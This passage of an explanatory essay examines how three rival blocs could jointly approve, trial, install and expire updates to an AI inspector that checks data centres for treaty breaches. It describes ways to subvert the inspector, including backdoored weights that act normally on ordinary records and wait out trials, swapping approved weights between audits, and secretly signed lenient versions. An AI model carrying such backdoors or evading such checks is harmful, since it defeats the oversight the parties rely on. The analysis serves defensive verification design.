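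An attested chip is much more convenient because the other blocs can check remotely which weights it has loaded, and companies already sell such chips. But there may be no chip that all three blocs trust. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. Petrie and Aarne judge that software protected by today's chips is probably not secure against a sophisticated party with unrestricted physical access, and a government has that access to machines in its own data centres.

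Petrie and Aarne hope to overcome this with a small dedicated processor whose design is public, so that each side can scan randomly chosen samples. Cankaya doubts that scanning is enough. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves no extra circuits to find. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Three decades of work on nuclear treaties produced mutually trusted chips only for extremely simple tasks.

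Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs, which is close to what happens in Cankaya's room. Comparing machines that different parties trust seems more reliable than attestation, which is still worth having as an extra obstacle.

### Three blocs with three signers each

Suppose three blocs each appoint three signers, and an update needs any six of the nine signatures. Three signers can be away without delaying an update, but two blocs can also approve one without the third. Only three of the 84 possible groups of six signers exclude a bloc, but that doesn't protect the third bloc, because the other two can choose to sign together.

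Blocs A and B could then install a version that treats a technique used mainly by C's companies as a sign of a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same danger for flexHEGs, proposed devices that would check or restrict what people do with AI chips and would accept new rules only with enough signatures. Whoever controlled enough votes could slow down a type of chip or model that one state relies on, perhaps to force it to share its technology. A and B might also use the same six signatures to change the voting rule. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the list of approvers, so A and B could delete C's keys.

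The alternative is to require two of three signatures in every bloc. Nobody can then impose an update on a bloc unless two of its signers agree, but any two signers from the same bloc can prevent all updates by refusing to sign. The last column of the table gives the chance that too few signers are available to approve an honest update, if each is unavailable 5 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Can two blocs impose an update on the third? | Fewest signers who can block | Chance of too few signers |
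|---|---|---|---|
| Any 6 of 9 | Yes | 4 | 0.06% |
| Any 7 of 9 | Only with one signer from the third | 3 | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 in every bloc | Only with two signers from the third | 2 | 2.2% |
| All 9 | No | 1 | 37% |

The flexHEG paper says a state needs $n-k$ votes to block an update, but it needs one more. With nine signers ($n$) and six required signatures ($k$), $n-k$ is three, and a bloc with three votes cannot block an update because the other six signers can still approve it. A negotiator who relied on the published figure would accidentally give up the veto.

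Petrie and Aarne describe how a device would apply a k-of-n rule. Like TUF's updater, it counts each listed signer only once, and it accepts the update when it has $k$ valid signatures. For the bloc rule, the device would run this check three times, once with each bloc's keys, using $k = 2$ each time. Software routinely checks signatures this way, but nobody has yet built the tamper-proof device into an inspector.

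The three signers from a bloc will probably vote the same way, because governments have an incentive to make them. The bloc rule then gives each bloc a veto, and having three keys mostly protects that veto against stolen keys and absent signers. The flexHEG paper recommends requiring every approver to sign, because major states would insist on a veto anyway. It concedes that the rules can then become only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

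Some states might prefer majority voting if they cannot tell who will be outvoted, because it stops one state from obstructing everyone else. A veto is most harmful when a bloc has learned to evade the installed weights and vetoes their replacement for that reason. An honest bloc would also refuse a bad update, so a refusal alone doesn't prove evasion. A bloc that refuses should give a testable reason, as a proposer does, and repeated refusals for reasons that don't hold up would be a warning sign.

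For new weights, the bloc rule still seems better, because a bloc that has an inspector imposed on it can leave the agreement, and then nobody inspects its data centres. Other decisions can have different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. Adding or removing signers should need the strictest rule.

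### Proving that no other version exists

Suppose an update needs six of nine signatures, and A and B secretly sign a lenient version 5b for their own data centres while showing C only version 5. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove that someone signed an update, because the signature is the proof. Proving that nobody signed one would probably require evidence from secure hardware in every device that holds a private key.

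The flexHEG paper describes a variation in which all the approvers sign a stricter version and some of them then secretly extend the life of the old one. They keep using it in a few data centres, and the machines there can't tell that a newer version exists.

A log makes the problem more manageable. If every inspector refuses weights that are not in the log, A and B cannot use version 5b until they log it, and then C can see it. This works only if the machines in A's building actually refuse unlogged weights, so C needs its own computer there.

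The flexHEG paper also suggests keeping each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. If a signer could show only signatures 41, 42 and 44, the other blocs would ask for number 43. The idea needs more research, and all the blocs would have to trust the device, which is the same problem the shared chip has.

The parties also have to decide how much to log. Logging every proposal, refusal and extension would show who keeps blocking what. But publishing the reason for an update, such as that version 4 misses split runs, would tell every company how to cheat until version 5 is in place. The log could instead hold a hash of the reason, made with a random number as before, and the parties could publish the full text once version 4 is no longer in use. The other blocs should ask for an explanation if the text never appears.

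### A month beside the old inspector

Before version 5 is installed, it and version 4 can examine the same real records for a month. Suppose they examine 20,000 records and both report the same 36 breaches. Version 5 alone reports another 29, of which 27 are split runs, as promised in its proposal. Version 4 alone reports four.

Those four need the most attention, because version 5 would let them pass. Suppose all four came from the same bloc. If each bloc supplied a third of the records, the chance of this happening by accident is

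$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{27}$$

or about 4 per cent. That is a reason to examine the four records in the closed room before anyone installs version 5, though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

The blocs must also decide which version's reports count during the trial. If only version 4's count, a flaw in the new weights can do no harm yet, but companies can keep splitting their runs undetected. If reports from either version count, inspectors catch the split runs, but innocent companies face false alarms from both versions. Counting both seems right as long as an alarm leads only to a closer look.

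A longer trial won't expose a backdoor whose owner waits for the trial to end, much as SUNBURST stayed idle for its first 12 days on a customer's server. Running the old version alongside the new one permanently would help more, because a violator would have to get past both. This roughly doubles the inspector's computing, which is acceptable if the inspector is a small part of the data centre.

### Installing the approved file

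All the data centres could switch to version 5 on the same day or one after another. A gradual switch limits the damage if the new version fails. But the flexHEG paper warns that a state could delay installing new rules until the others have installed them, and would meanwhile be the only one able to break them. A compromise is to try version 5 in one data centre per bloc for a week and then switch all the others together.

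Installation can be voluntary or compulsory. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient as long as machines report which version they run, because the other parties can then see who is behind. To force updates, they would require each machine to regularly obtain a new licence that names the oldest version allowed. Someone can deliver the licence by hand to a machine with no internet connection. With three-month licences, an operator can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but mean more work for everyone.

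A data centre could install the approved weights, show them to visiting auditors and use different ones the rest of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quick test for this substitution. The operator records every intermediate value the network produced for one answer and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random value in the output, recalculates it from the approved weights and the values that fed into it, then picks one of those values and repeats the check until it reaches the input. The test takes the operator milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes.

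In experiments on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test never missed a model that behaved very differently from the approved one, but its guarantee covers only such models. A copy of version 5 with a backdoor would behave almost identically to the original on ordinary records, so the test might well miss it. The checker also sees some of the network's internal values, which is a drawback if the weights are secret.

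A closed room with three sets of computers allows a simpler solution, in which each bloc loads its own copy of the approved file, confirms the hash and compares verdicts with the others. A dishonest operator would have to replace the weights on its rivals' machines too. Small rounding differences between the machines would matter only for scores close to the alarm threshold. Cankaya argues that computers can reproduce each other's results exactly if they record the order of the calculations.

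### When the approval lapses

The flexHEG paper recommends that each approved version should expire, for example after three months, or after one month while the system is new and likely to contain mistakes. A majority of approvers could extend the approval if the parties can't agree on a successor. If one approver could grant an extension alone, it could secretly keep an old version valid. But under majority rule with three approvers, any two can threaten to let the approval lapse unless the third meets their demands.

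What happens if the approval lapses with nothing to replace it decides who gains from a deadlock.

- **Inspection stops.** A bloc that wants to cheat only has to refuse every update and every extension.
- **The old version carries on indefinitely.** This suits a bloc that has learned how to evade it.
- **The data centres shut down or accept strict limits.** Every bloc then loses something, but the one that depends least on AI can hold out longest and demand concessions.

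The blocs' best option may be to let six of nine signers extend version 4 for a few months at a time while adding other kinds of inspection. Baker and colleagues describe staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. These would also give a bloc with something to hide a reason to avoid a deadlock. A fallback inspector that nobody can withdraw would prevent the deadlock, but Petrie and Aarne note that repairing a flaw in it would require every user's cooperation.

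The parties may want to go back to older weights, for instance if version 5 starts flagging innocent companies. A well-designed updater refuses older version numbers, so they would have to approve the old weights again as version 6, much as Debian reissued a clean xz under a higher number. A quick procedure for this limits the harm from false alarms, but it also lets a bloc return everybody to a version that it knows how to evade. If the request comes from a party that version 5 has just flagged, the others should investigate the finding before they agree.

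### Emergency updates

Some problems can't wait for a month's trial. The inspector might be leaking secrets through its verdicts, or a violator might already be exploiting a weakness in it. The rules for stopping the inspector need to differ from the rules for changing its weights.

A bloc that thinks the inspector is leaking its secrets should be able to stop it at once, but a bloc that is about to cheat would also want that power. Cankaya's design largely resolves this conflict by separating the recording of evidence from its evaluation. Simple devices on the network cables send out hashes of the data that passes through, and the operator has to store the full data. Any bloc could then suspend the inspector's verdicts in its own data centres for a week while the recording continues, and a repaired inspector could examine the backlog. If the recording stopped as well, the other blocs would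 have good reason for alarm.

New weights are more dangerous because an emergency is a good excuse for skipping the checks. An emergency version could still need two of three signatures in every bloc, with only the replay and a day of tests beforehand. It should expire after two weeks unless it passes the full procedure. The blocs should also count emergencies, since one a year is believable but one before every politically awkward inspection would be suspicious.

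### Power that signatures leave untouched

Signers can only accept or reject the version proposed to them, so whoever chooses the proposal has an advantage, which can be large. Political scientists call this agenda-setting power. Suppose an inspector's strictness is rated from 0 to 10, and the current version, version 4, is at 2. Bloc A wants 8, B wants 5 and C wants 4, and each bloc votes for any version closer to its preference than the current one.

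If C makes the proposal, it can suggest 4, and everyone accepts. If A makes it, A can suggest anything up to just under 6, because C still prefers that to 2. Under the six-of-nine rule, A needs only B's support and can suggest almost 8. The proposer also gains if the old inspector gets worse. If version 4 falls to 0 because companies have learned to evade it, C will accept anything below 8, even under the bloc rule. A therefore benefits from waiting, which is another reason to let every bloc make proposals.

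The advantage is greater still if only A has the people and chips to train the inspector, because B and C can refuse a version but can't offer another. A can favour its own companies without a backdoor by collecting few examples of the evasions they would use. The replay will match, the labels will be correct, and the tests will miss the gap unless B or C has thought of the same evasions. The blocs could require each member to supply a third of the training examples and take turns at training, with the others replaying the run. A bloc without the necessary experts would need time and help to build a team.

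Whoever words the inspector's question also influences its findings. An inspector asked to look for "clear evidence of a run above the limit" will pass records that it would report if asked whether they are "consistent with" such a run. Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified technical rule may not address the concern behind it. For example, a limit on the size of a single run does not restrict a run split into smaller ones until the parties define which runs count as one.

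The effect of changing the alarm threshold is easier to measure. Suppose 10,000 records include 20 breaches. At a threshold of 0.5, an inspector might catch 18 of them and flag 100 innocent companies. At 0.9, it might catch eight and flag five. Parties that fear secret breaches will want the lower threshold, and those with many companies to protect will want the higher one. Because the choice is political, a change to the threshold should not be approved by a smaller majority as if it were a minor technical setting.

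Somebody also has to decide what an alarm means. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether a fault or fraud caused it. The inspector deters nobody if the accused party can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if every malfunction counts as a violation. The blocs can agree beforehand on the stages of an investigation and how much each stage may reveal. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any system that can punish as well as detect, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. If an alarm could shut down a data centre automatically, whoever chose the alarm threshold would in effect decide which data centres stay open.
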